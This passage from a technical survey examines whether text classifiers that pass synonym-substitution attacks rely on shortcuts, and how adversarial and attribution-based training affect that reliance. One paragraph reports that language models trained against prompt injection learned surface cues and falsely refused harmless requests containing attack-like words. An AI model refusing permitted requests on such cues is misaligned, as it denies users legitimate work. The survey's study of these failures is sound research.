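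Jia and colleagues noticed that this gives a network a strong incentive to rely on words that have no substitutes. Their substitute lists cover a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and a network could raise its certified accuracy by basing its predictions on words outside that vocabulary. They did not consider this a valid way to be robust in general, so they deleted those words from the IMDB reviews. But they kept the 24,389 words inside the vocabulary, nearly half of it, that also have no near neighbours, and the same incentive should apply to these. How much this matters depends on how often they occur in actual reviews, which may be much less than half the time. On SNLI, the test changes only the second sentence of each pair, so it never tests cues in the first.

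Names have no synonyms. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name changes what the review is about, so a synonym test has to leave the name unchanged. The same is true of message headers like those in the newsgroup posts. A shortcut can also be a property of the whole text, such as its word count, which stays the same when one word is substituted for another. A classifier that called every review of more than 200 words negative would pass any test of this kind, and its robustness certificates would be valid.

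Word overlap between two sentences is a less clear case. A classifier might learn that a second sentence usually follows from the first if it repeats words from it. TextFooler can reduce this overlap. For one pair in SNLI, where the first sentence described a child with a beach ball, it changed "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore", and BERT's label changed. The swap removed two words that the sentences had shared, which may be why the label changed. But if a classifier measures overlap by the similarity of word vectors, the swap would barely reduce it.

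Even when the test replaces the shortcut, the synonym may carry the same signal, as "cartoon" might for "animated". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared the words that TextFooler removed and inserted in successful attacks on AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic. The removed words had their highest relative frequency in the correct class 67% of the time, the inserted words only 25%. TextFooler therefore tends to succeed by finding a synonym associated with another class, and a shortcut whose synonyms all point to the same class is hard for it to attack.

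A prediction can also rest on several redundant shortcuts. Replacing one of two redundant cues changes little, just as deleting one does. This protects a prediction only if the test cannot change all the cues at once, either because some have no substitutes or because the test limits the number of replacements. Such limits are common, and BERT-Attack, for example, may replace at most 40% of a text's words. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that the predictions of both CNNs and LSTMs were harder to change when a text contained several strongly positive or negative words. Such words are usually good reasons for a label, but redundant shortcuts can protect a prediction in the same way.

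Finally, the search may have failed. TextFooler never goes back to a word it has already replaced, so it can miss combinations that would have worked. Jin and colleagues tested how much the quality of the search matters by choosing words at random instead of by importance, while replacing the same share of them. BERT was still 68.3% accurate on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. A tester using only the random search would have counted more than half of the reviews as robust when a better search could change their labels.

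Nguyen Tung and colleagues compared two attacks that differ in a similar way. On 8,000 Amazon reviews, A2T succeeded 18.7% of the time and their own attack 36.2%, so at least 17.5% of the reviews survived A2T but not the other attack. Part of this difference arises because the attacks take their synonyms from different sources. A certificate rules out the possibility that the search missed a substitution that would have worked, but it leaves the other explanations for a review's survival open.

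### Predictions that survive any replacement

La Malfa and colleagues also tested replacements that are not synonyms. They define the maximal safe radius of a text as how far its word vectors can move, in any direction, before the label can change. Computing this radius exactly is impractical for real networks, so they compute a lower bound, within which the label is guaranteed not to change, and find an upper bound by searching for replacements that change the label. If the lower bound for a word is greater than the diameter of the whole space of word vectors, no replacement for that word can change the label.

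For a CNN and some IMDB reviews, the guarantee was so strong that replacing any single word with any other, however absurd, would not have changed the label. These cases were exceptional. The network used very short word vectors, for instance of ten numbers, which it had learned along with the task. These vectors captured whether a word was positive or negative but not its full meaning. On a collection of short review sentences, the guaranteed distance averaged 28% of the diameter with vectors of five numbers and only 0.2% with vectors of 100.

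For the certified reviews, the label does not depend on the meaning of any one word, taken alone. This can be reasonable when a review complains about the plot, the acting and the music, because the review is still negative if one of the complaints turns into praise. It is a mistake when the verdict depends on one word. "I would gladly recommend it" and "I would never recommend it" differ by one word, and a classifier that gives them the same label gets one of them wrong. The guarantee does not distinguish between these cases. It also does not establish whether replacing several words together would change the label, so it does not show that the classifier ignores meaning. A classifier that looked only at the length of the review would receive the same guarantee for every word, although its label would not depend on meaning at all.

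La Malfa and colleagues also use the radius as an attribution, reasoning that a word is important if a small change to it could affect the label. In one positive review, this method identified "many" as important, which LIME had not. To confirm the result, they replaced "many" with "worst", which made the label negative. However, the change may have come entirely from "worst". A classifier that gave "many" no weight could respond the same way, so a label change after a substitution doesn't show that the classifier relied on the original word.

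### The Amazon review

Nguyen Tung and colleagues describe a shortcut that passes a synonym test. They gave a BERT classifier an Amazon review containing "too slow", "rough patch", "sloggin" and "give up". The classifier correctly labelled it negative, with high confidence. But according to LIME, the words that contributed most to this prediction included "back", "the", "anything" and "through", which have nothing to do with either label.

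They first attacked this prediction with TextAttack, a library of ready-made attacks, and the label did not change. Next they wrote an altered version by hand. They took the words that LIME had marked as evidence for "negative" and replaced them with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings:

| Original | Replacement | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| idea | recommendation | anything | whatsoever |
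| but | nevertheless | slow | obtuse |
| it | this | I | me |
| the | this | through | by |
| back | end | not | n't |

The classifier still labelled the review negative.

Two other changes, however, reversed the classifier's label. When Nguyen Tung and colleagues deleted some of the four unrelated words, the classifier labelled the review positive, even though all the negative phrases were still there. They then inserted "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review that the classifier had labelled correctly and confidently. The label changed to negative, although the reviewer's opinion was the same.

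The attack run with TextAttack may have failed because it skipped stop words and so could not change the shortcut. Jin and colleagues give "the" as an example of a stop word, and lists of stop words often include "back", "anything" and "through" as well. However, Nguyen Tung and colleagues do not name the attack they used, and it may have failed for some other reason.

This explanation cannot account for the handmade version, which replaced all four words at once. The replacements may have carried some of the same signal, or the rest of the review may have been enough for a negative label. The deletions are evidence against the second possibility, because the rest of the review was not enough when some of the four words were missing. It could still be right if the deletions did more than remove cues, for example by producing broken sentences unlike anything in the training data. The first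 possibility seems more likely, but the evidence is inconclusive. One handmade text also does not establish that the prediction is robust, since another combination of synonyms might have changed the label. Nguyen Tung and colleagues therefore conclude only that the model is robust to "certain adversarial examples".

LIME's list of words is weak evidence by itself because it may not be faithful, which Nguyen Tung and colleagues name as a threat to the validity of their work. The deletions and insertions are better evidence because they show what the classifier does whether or not LIME is right. But Nguyen Tung and colleagues do not report deleting the same number of words that LIME had not marked, or inserting three other common words into the positive review. If those changes had also altered the label, the classifier would be sensitive to damaged text in general rather than reliant on "back"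 and "through". They present the review as an illustration, so it shows that a prediction can pass a synonym test and still change after such deletions or insertions, but not how often this happens.

### Whether the substitutes keep the meaning

Some of the ten replacements are poor. "Obtuse" can replace "slow" when it describes a person's mind, but not the pace of a story, and "me" is ungrammatical in most places where "I" is correct. Automatic attacks have the same problem. Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks they analysed do not preserve the meaning of the text.

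Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler and three other attacks on BERT classifiers for news items and Yelp reviews. For each attack, crowd workers rated 100 replacements in context, with the changed word highlighted, on a seven-point scale where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the meaning was preserved. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5, as did 3% of those from BAE, an attack that uses BERT itself to suggest words that fit the context. Hauser and colleagues count an altered text as valid only if every replacement in it is valid. If 24% of replacements are acceptable and each is independent of the others, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has a 6% chance, and a text with three has about a 1% chance. Averaged over the number of words that TextFooler actually replaces, the chance is about 4%.

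So the figure of 96% to 99% is a calculation, not a count of altered texts that people rejected. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that replacements are not independent, but they expect the true share of valid attacks to be even lower, partly because people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. The true share could also be higher. If 24% of the texts contained only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, 24% of the attacks would be valid, however many words each changed. Hauser and colleagues also ran TextFooler with a similarity threshold of 0.5 for individual words, looser than the 0.7 that Jin and colleagues describe.

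Jin and colleagues had also asked people and got much better results. Their judges gave the original and altered versions of short film reviews the same label 92% of the time, and rated their similarity at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hauser and colleagues think that people who compare whole texts overlook the details, and that judges need to see the changed passage. But the two studies also measured different things. A replacement can change a sentence's meaning without changing its label, as when "good" becomes "decent" in a positive review. A robustness test requires only that the true label stay the same, so many of the attacks that Hauser and colleagues reject may still be fair tests of a classifier.

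TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so many small differences can add up to a large one. Differences also add up in lists of neighbouring words. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, and those words to their neighbours, "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible" all ended up in one group of 19,122 words. When Hauser and colleagues changed TextFooler to always compare with the original text, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on the news items and from 90% to 49% on the Yelp reviews. When they also raised the similarity thresholds for words and texts, it fell to 8% and 11% respectively.

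A changed label is therefore weak evidence against a classifier until someone has read the altered text, because the label can change for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. The new label may be correct because the substitution changed the meaning. Jin and colleagues give the example of "a kid is running", which follows from a description of a running kid, whereas "a girl is running" does not. The classifier may also never have learned the new word properly. In the news items, the words that TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, and the words it inserted appeared a median of 18 times.

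An unchanged label can also be misleading. If a replacement reverses what the reviewer meant, a classifier that keeps its label has made a mistake, but the test counts it as a success. Stricter thresholds remove such replacements, but they also leave fewer words that the test can change, so a shortcut is more likely to go untested. BAE, which already required the altered text to be very similar to the original, changed 14% of BERT's labels on the news items. When Hauser and colleagues also required each new word to be moderately similar to the old one, so few candidates remained that the rate fell to 0.3%. Almost every correct prediction then passes the test, including any that rest on shortcuts.

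## What training for robustness does to a model's reasons

A developer whose classifier fails a synonym test can train it until it passes. In adversarial training, the usual method, the developer attacks the classifier, adds the altered texts to the training data with their original labels, and trains it again, often several times. Attacks then succeed less often. The classifier may have learned that "unhurried" means roughly the same as "slow". It may also now rely less on words like "slow" and more on features the attack doesn't change.

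### What the training rewards

Suppose two rules sort reviews into positive and negative, with invented figures for their accuracy. The first uses the words that express the reviewer's opinion. It labels every unaltered review correctly but only 70% of reviews under a synonym attack, because it does not cover some of the substitutes. The second uses a website name in the header, which the attack cannot replace, and it labels 90% of reviews correctly with or without an attack.

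Ordinary training favours the opinion words, which score 100% against the header's 90%. If all the training reviews are attacked, the opinion words drop to 70% and training favours the header, which still scores 90%. If the developer attacks only a share p of the reviews, the opinion words score 100 − 30p percent, so the header scores higher once p is more than a third. The header is still no better a reason than before, because on reviews from a new website it is no more accurate than chance, while the opinion words still score 100% on unaltered reviews.

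A real network can combine the two rules instead of choosing one. It can also learn the synonyms, because "unhurried" appears in the attacked reviews with the same label as "slow". If this raised the accuracy of the opinion words under attack from 70% to 95%, they would again be more accurate than the header. The outcome therefore depends on how hard the synonyms are to learn, how reliable the shortcut is and whether the attack can change the shortcut.

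### Linear models and images

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked out this incentive for linear regression. The target is Y = θ*·X + W, where X is a list of normally distributed features, θ* holds their true weights and W is noise. The core features determine Y apart from the noise. The other features, called spurious, are correlated with the core features but have true weights of zero, so they don't help predict Y once the core features are known. Ordinary training minimises the average squared error, and with enough data it recovers θ* and gives the spurious features no weight.

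In adversarial training, an attacker may add any change δ of size at most ε to the input, and the developer minimises the average of the worst squared error:

E[ max (Y − θ·(X + δ))² ], where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

The p in ℓp determines how the size of a change is measured. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all the features, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the vector of changes, and the ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change. An ℓ∞ attacker can therefore change every feature by ε at once, while an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker has to divide a budget among them.

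For a linear model, the worst allowed change increases the error by exactly ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. If σ² is the mean squared error without an attack, the adversarial loss works out as

(1 − 2/π)·σ² + (√(2/π)·σ + ε‖θ‖_q)².

The attack thus acts as a penalty on large weights, and its norm determines how their size is measured. Suppose a spurious feature is nearly a copy of a core feature, so that a weight of 1 on the core feature predicts about as well as a weight of 0.5 on each. Against an ℓ2 attacker, the penalty depends on the length of θ, which falls from 1 to 0.71 when the model splits the weight between the two features. Against an ℓ1 attacker, it depends on the largest weight, which falls from 1 to 0.5. Using the spurious feature therefore reduces the penalty in both cases. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the penalty depends on the sum of the weights, which is 1 either way, so using the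 spurious feature doesn't reduce it.

That changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on it contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the sum of the weights falls to 1/3. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they minimised the loss numerically for two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, a larger budget ε moved more of the weight to the spurious features. Under ℓ∞ attacks, this happened only after they scaled up those features. When they then disturbed the correlation between core and spurious features, performance fell more for models that used all five features than for models restricted to the core features.

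Most synonym attacks resemble the ℓ∞ case, because replacing one word does not limit changes to the others unless the attack caps the number of replacements. A word with no substitutes is like a feature whose scale is too large for the attack to disturb. By this analogy, synonym training should increase reliance on shortcuts mainly when they are in words the attack cannot change. The analogy is imperfect because the theorem assumes numerical features that are either core or spurious, whereas a word in a text can be both.

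Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty image classifiers, made by training two sizes of ResNet, a standard image network, against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks of five strengths. They compared these with the same networks trained normally. One test used objects pasted onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or chosen at random. The difference in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds measures how much a classifier relies on backgrounds. It was larger than after normal training for nine of the ten models trained against ℓ2 attacks, but for only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. For the larger network and the strongest ℓ2 attack, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% after normal training.

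A second test used birds that usually appeared against a matching background in training, water birds on water and land birds on land. Mismatched backgrounds lowered accuracy more for all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models than for normally trained models. The evidence is good for ℓ2 attacks but weak for ℓ∞ attacks, where five or six out of ten is about what one would expect if the training made no difference.

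Adversarially trained models are also less accurate in general, which could explain why they do badly on unusual pictures. To check this, Moayeri and colleagues compared results on two further collections. In one, blur and noise damaged both the object and the background, and the adversarially trained models kept about the same proportion of their ordinary accuracy as normal models did. In the other, household objects were photographed in unfamiliar settings and positions, and the adversarially trained models kept a smaller proportion than the normal ones, so the extra loss appeared only where the usual background was missing.

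In an experiment similar to the header example, Moayeri and colleagues gave most pictures from five classes a slight red tint and most from the other five a slight green one, with the tints reversed in the remaining pictures. The more reliable the tint was, the more accurate the classifier was under attack, as long as the test pictures were tinted too. This gain in accuracy was up to four times as large under attack as without one. A model can therefore become more robust to the attack by depending on a shortcut such as a tint.

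Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for conditions under which the opposite happens. They trained a linear classifier, used it to perturb the training data, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then compared the two classifiers on test data in which the shortcut was unrelated to the label. They varied how often the shortcut agreed with the label in training (ζ) and how far apart the two classes were on each feature.

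ℓ2 perturbations brought no consistent improvement. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the second classifier did better in many cases where the shortcut was only moderately reliable. When the shortcut was very reliable, it did better only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the shortcut did. When the shortcut was both very reliable and the clearer of the two, both kinds of perturbation made the classifier worse.

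A small calculation suggests why. An ℓ∞ perturbation moves every feature by ε against the true label. If the core feature lies at distance μ₁ from zero on the side of the label, its average signal falls from μ₁ to μ₁ − ε. The shortcut points the wrong way in a share 1 − ζ of the cases, so its average signal falls from (2ζ − 1)μ₂ to (2ζ − 1)μ₂ − ε. Taking ε = 0.01, the value that Wang and colleagues use in their main illustration:

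| μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (shortcut) | ζ | Core signal lost | Shortcut signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.0% | 0.4% |

An ℓ∞ perturbation can shift every feature by the same ε, which removes a larger share of a weak signal than of a strong one. Training therefore makes the model rely more on whichever feature was stronger to begin with. An ℓ2 perturbation instead changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it barely affects a weak shortcut.

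The two papers agree that the worst case is a shortcut that is strong and easy to learn, and that ℓ∞ attacks do less harm than ℓ2 attacks. But neither uses text data. Wang and colleagues used only synthetic data with two features and linear classifiers, partly because it is hard to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes in real data. Their results show that robust training need not increase reliance on shortcuts, but they don't show which of their cases would apply to a review or a news item.

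### Synonym training and antonyms

For text, the most direct evidence comes from Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They distinguish two ways in which an altered text can fool a classifier. In a fickle example, the true label stays the same but the classifier changes its prediction. In an obstinate example, the true label changes but the classifier keeps its prediction. If O(x) is the true label of a text and x′ is the altered version, then

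- x′ is fickle if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and O(x′) = O(x);
- x′ is obstinate if f(x′) = f(x) and O(x′) ≠ O(x).

Synonym attacks are used to find fickle examples. Chen and colleagues find obstinate ones by replacing a single word with an antonym. In one pair of sentences, the first said that employers were still driving, and the second said that employers had "continued to operate motor vehicles". BERT correctly judged that the second followed from the first. When "employee" replaced "employers" in the second sentence, it no longer followed, but BERT gave the same answer with 99.5% confidence. BERT also judged two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems to be duplicates, and still did so after "sameness" replaced "difference" in one of them.

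Synonym training teaches a classifier to ignore small changes, which can make it less fickle but more obstinate, meaning that it more often keeps its label when a change in meaning should alter it. Such training treats texts as equivalent when their representations are close together, but this distance does not always match the difference in meaning. A text with many synonyms swapped in can be further from the original than a text with one antonym. If the classifier learns to give the same label to every text within the larger distance, it will also give that label to the text with the antonym.

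Chen and colleagues measured this on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs like SNLI but from more varied writing. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, in several ways. SAFER training replaces words at random with near neighbours in each round, without checking whether the replacements fool the classifier. A2T training uses replacements from an attack on the classifier itself. The table also includes their own balanced method. The attack figures give the share of correct predictions for which the attack succeeded, so lower is better in both columns.

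| Model and training | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, normal | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
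| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER training cut the success of synonym attacks by more than two thirds, but it raised the success of antonym attacks by about 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. A developer who looked only at accuracy and the synonym test would have missed the increase. A2T reduced synonym attacks' success less and changed the success of antonym attacks by only about one point.

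The size of the trade-off varies, and synonym training does not always make a classifier more obstinate. On Quora question pairs, SAFER raised the antonym figure for BERT from 44.9% to 50.1%, while A2T lowered it to 36.3%. On SNLI, SAFER reduced the synonym figure from 27.5% to 4.2% and raised the antonym figure by only about 2 points. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of swapping antonyms, they found a trade-off on the Quora questions but no significant one on MNLI.

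A classifier that keeps the answer "follows" after an antonym swap may be relying on a shortcut, such as how many words the two sentences share, or its training may have taught it to ignore antonyms. Chen and colleagues took their synonyms from the nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors based on which words occur together. Antonyms often occur in the same contexts, so "bad" may have been on the list of substitutes for "good". If it was, SAFER trained the classifier to treat the two words as interchangeable, and better synonym lists might remove much of the problem.

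The antonym figures are also probably too high for every model, since an antonym does not always change the right answer. In Chen and colleagues' example, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies "we should have some outdoor activities", and it still does if "great" is replaced with "bad". They reduced the problem by choosing tasks where antonyms usually matter and leaving out pairs whose label an antonym was unlikely to change. The comparison between training methods is more reliable than the absolute figures, because all the models faced the same kind of attack.

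Language models trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, provide clearer evidence of shortcuts. They learned to reject attacks partly by learning what attacks look like. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that these models also refused harmless requests because of their position in the prompt or because they contained a word common in attacks. Inserting one such word raised false refusals by up to 50%, while inserting a comparable technical term did not.

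### Training on both kinds of example

The balanced method in the table tries to correct the mismatch between distance and meaning. For each training text x, Chen and colleagues make one version x_f with synonyms and one version x_o with an antonym. They then add a term to the ordinary loss that depends on the distances d between the network's representations of these texts:

max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o)).

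The term is zero only if the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version by at least a margin m. Training therefore pulls synonyms towards the original and pushes antonyms away. Another version of the method uses a separate term for each effect, and the developer can weight the two differently. When Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the synonym term, antonym attacks became more successful.

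For BERT on MNLI, the balanced method reduced the success rate of antonym attacks from 57.5% to 34.3% with no loss of accuracy. It also made synonym attacks less successful than normal training did, but they still worked 25.7% of the time, against 10.6% after SAFER. The gap with SAFER was wider for RoBERTa, where synonym attacks succeeded 27.5% of the time, nearly three times as often as after SAFER and only about 3 points less than after normal training. A developer who chose by synonym robustness would therefore choose SAFER for both models.

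It is harder to tell how much the balanced method improves a classifier's reasons. The antonyms in training and in the test both came from WordNet, so the classifier was trained on the same kind of change it was tested on. It may have learned what the sentences mean, or only to treat a pair of opposite words as a sign of a different label. The second would be a new shortcut, because an antonym doesn't always change the label. Changing a sentence to "the weather is bad", for example, can leave the label the same.

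### Training for consistent reasons

Chen and Ji tried to train a model's reasons directly, to prevent cases like the film review whose most important word changed from "clever" to "cinema" after a synonym swap. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't address this because its loss depends only on the labels.

Their method, FLAT, gives each word in the vocabulary an importance φ between 0 and 1. During training, φ is the probability that the classifier sees the word at all, because a random mask hides the rest. Afterwards, the classifier multiplies each word's embedding by its φ. The loss is

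L_pred + γ·Σ |φ(w) − φ(w′)|,

where the sum runs over every word w that the attack replaced and its substitute w′. L_pred is the usual loss on the original and altered texts, with an extra term that favours uncertain masks. This keeps most words near 0.5, so that only words that help a great deal with prediction move towards 1 and unhelpful ones towards 0. The second part of the loss penalises the classifier for treating "fantastic" as important and "marvelous" as unimportant. Chen and Ji attack the classifier, train it on the results, and repeat this three to five times.

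To measure consistency, they computed attributions for the original and the altered text and compared the two word rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if the rankings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives their results for BERT under TextFooler, with accuracy under attack followed by the consistency of attributions from integrated gradients.

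| Texts | Normal training | Adversarial training | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST2) | 4.7%, 0.35 | 5.6%, 0.33 | 12.4%, 0.44 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.8%, 0.38 | 23.3%, 0.34 | 28.4%, 0.46 |
| News items (AG News) | 11.8%, 0.39 | 30.7%, 0.25 | 32.3%, 0.45 |
| Questions by type (TREC) | 37.6%, 0.44 | 40.0%, 0.52 | 55.0%, 0.58 |

The middle column gives the most direct evidence on whether robust training improves a model's reasons. On the news items, adversarial training nearly tripled BERT's accuracy under attack, but the consistency of its attributions fell from 0.39 to 0.25. On the IMDB reviews, accuracy under attack rose sixfold and consistency fell slightly. After training, BERT kept its label in more cases, but judging by the attributions, its reasons varied more than before.

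FLAT did better on both measures for all four collections, and it hardly affected accuracy on unaltered texts. The gain depended heavily on the network. On the short film reviews, a CNN's accuracy under attack rose from 2.0% to 37.1%, while BERT's rose only from 4.7% to 12.4%, so most attacks on BERT still worked. Both parts of the method seem necessary. With an LSTM on the same reviews, accuracy under attack was 17.8% with the full loss, 10.0% without the penalty on differences in importance, and 8.2% without the term that favours uncertain masks.

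The classifiers were also more robust to attacks that weren't used in training. After training on TextFooler's examples, the same CNN was 48.4% accurate under BAE, compared with 37.1% after normal training. This suggests that what a model learns through FLAT isn't specific to one attack program. But the other attacks were also mostly word substitutions, so they don't test for shortcuts that word substitution doesn't affect.

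Consistent reasons can still be bad, as they were for the classifier that relied on "back" and "through". FLAT may strengthen such a shortcut. If "back" starts with an importance of 0.9 and its substitute "end" with 0.4, lowering the first or raising the second reduces the penalty equally. If "back" is useful in training, the importance of "end" is likely to rise, and the classifier would then pass the next synonym test more easily. The penalty also does not apply to words that the attack never replaces.

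Chen and Ji do not claim otherwise, and they explicitly leave aside how reliable the attribution methods are. But they got similar results with LIME, which makes it less likely that the improvement is specific to one attribution method.

### Telling the classifier which words to ignore

If a developer already knows which words are shortcuts, the loss can directly discourage their use. An older method, "right for the right reasons", adds a penalty on the gradient of the output with respect to every feature marked as irrelevant. The penalty is small when the output is insensitive to those features. But the method computes the gradient only at the training texts, and in a sharply curved network the gradient may be small there and large nearby. The classifier would then have a low penalty and still respond when a marked word changed.

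Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest gradient that can arise when the marked features change:

loss(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, where the maximum is over changes ξ of size less than ε.

The mask m is 1 for an irrelevant feature and 0 for a relevant one, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. Only the irrelevant features can therefore change, and only their gradients count. If those gradients stay small throughout the range, changing the irrelevant features cannot alter the output much. This is a kind of robustness training in which the perturbation set contains changes to suspected shortcuts instead of synonym substitutions.

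No one can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so the method approximates it in several ways. For text, the most successful approximation goes through the marked words in order and replaces each with the word from a list of known shortcuts that gives the largest gradient. It then applies the penalty to the resulting text.

Ghitu and colleagues tested this on IMDB reviews with BERT. They put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. They inserted one of the two words at random in the test reviews. The table gives the average accuracy over groups of test reviews and accuracy for the worst group.

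| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Right for the right reasons | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| Penalty with random replacements | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Penalty with the worst replacements found | 86.8% | 83.0% |

After normal training, BERT evidently relied almost entirely on the inserted word, since doing so gives the right answer about half the time when the word is random. With the strongest penalty, it recovered most of the ability to judge the reviews themselves. The worst-group figure had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, so the ranking of the three penalties is less certain than their advantage over normal training.

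This is a favourable test, because Ghitu and colleagues planted the main shortcut themselves and so could mark it. They listed other shortcut words using Wang and Culotta's method. They acknowledge that a model trained to avoid some of its shortcuts may rely more on the others. In the header example, a penalty on the website's name might just make the classifier rely on the reviewer's name instead. In their image experiments, poor marking did more harm than sparse marking, especially when the marks also covered part of what the model should use.

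Other methods mark good reasons instead of bad ones. People highlight the words that justify a label, and training pushes the classifier's attributions towards those words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites work in which this guidance did not necessarily help on texts from a new domain. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) notes that models often learn patterns that differ from what people perceive, which makes the two hard to align, so its method does not force every attribution to match what people expect. A classifier can also learn to produce the desired attributions without changing what it does, as in the image experiments where attributions shifted far towards the clothing but accuracy hardly changed.

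Invariant risk minimisation does not require the developer to mark individual words. The developer supplies several sets of training texts in which the shortcut is reliable to different degrees, and the loss favours cues that relate to the label in the same way in every set. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, found that this method rejected artificial shortcuts in text and reduced reliance on actors' names, but cues that carried some real meaning needed a carefully chosen penalty. Synonym training provides no such variation, so if a header appears with the same label in every altered copy of a review, training on those copies does not discourage the classifier from relying on the header.

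### Whether removing shortcuts costs robustness

If shortcuts can make a model more robust, removing them might make it less so. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Generalized but not Robust?*, using RoBERTa on SNLI. They compared normal training with debiasing and filtering. Debiasing models known biases during training so that the classifier learns to ignore them. Filtering removes the 90% of training pairs that simple classifiers label most easily, because these are more likely to contain shortcuts.

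They measured accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs, on several other datasets, and on SNLI pairs altered in six ways, including replacing words with synonyms and swapping characters.

| Training | SNLI | Other collections | Altered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.6% | 61.7% | 79.7% |
| Debiasing | 81.8% | 63.4% | 80.1% |
| Filtering | 62.6% | 65.8% | 64.3% |

Debiasing improved accuracy on the other collections by nearly 2 points and on altered pairs by less than half a point. An attack program also needed slightly more attempts to fool the debiased classifier, 54.8 on average instead of 53.6. In a question-answering task, debiasing raised accuracy on altered questions from 59.5% to 60.6%. These gains are small, but there is no sign that removing known biases made the classifiers less robust.

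On SNLI, filtering lowered accuracy by 27 points on ordinary pairs and by 15 on altered pairs. Gokhale and colleagues conclude from the second drop that filtering badly damages robustness. But the filtered classifier did no worse on altered pairs than on ordinary ones, while the normal classifier did about 10 points worse and the debiased one less than 2. Filtering and debiasing therefore both made the classifier more robust if robustness means how little accuracy it loses when pairs are altered, but filtering made it much less accurate on the altered pairs themselves.

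Filtering also left only a tenth of the data, which may account for some of the damage. To separate the effect of filtering from the effect of having less data, Gokhale and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits on equally large sets of filtered or randomly chosen images. The classifiers trained on filtered sets were still less accurate on new kinds of digits, so the loss of data did not explain all of the damage on that task. Removing easy examples may remove shortcuts, but it also removes sound evidence that a classifier could learn to use.

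## Tests that remove the cue or change the meaning

A synonym test keeps a text's meaning, but it usually keeps the cue too. To find out which one a classifier relies on, a tester has to change one without changing the other, or cut the text until only the cue is left.

### Four edits to one sentence

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes a classifier for Kindle book reviews that had learned to treat "free" as a sign of a negative review, because the word is frequent in negative ones. In one of these, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", the word that justifies the label is "boring". The table shows four ways to edit such a review, and how a classifier that relied entirely on "free" would respond.

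| Edit | Edited text | True label | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the cue, keep the meaning | This was a book that sounded boring to me | Negative | No longer has grounds for "negative" |
| Insert the cue into a text with a different label | I enjoyed this free book | Positive | Negative |
| Change the meaning, keep the cue | This was a free book that sounded interesting to me | Positive | Negative |
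| Strip the text down to the cue | free | None | Negative |

Nguyen Tung and colleagues used deletion and insertion on their Amazon review. Inserting a cue and changing a review's meaning can produce very similar texts, here a positive review that contains "free", but they support different conclusions. The reviews before and after an insertion differ only in the cue, so a changed label points to that cue. If the label stays the same after the meaning changes, the classifier missed something important, but the test doesn't show which cue it relied on.

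### Stripping a text down

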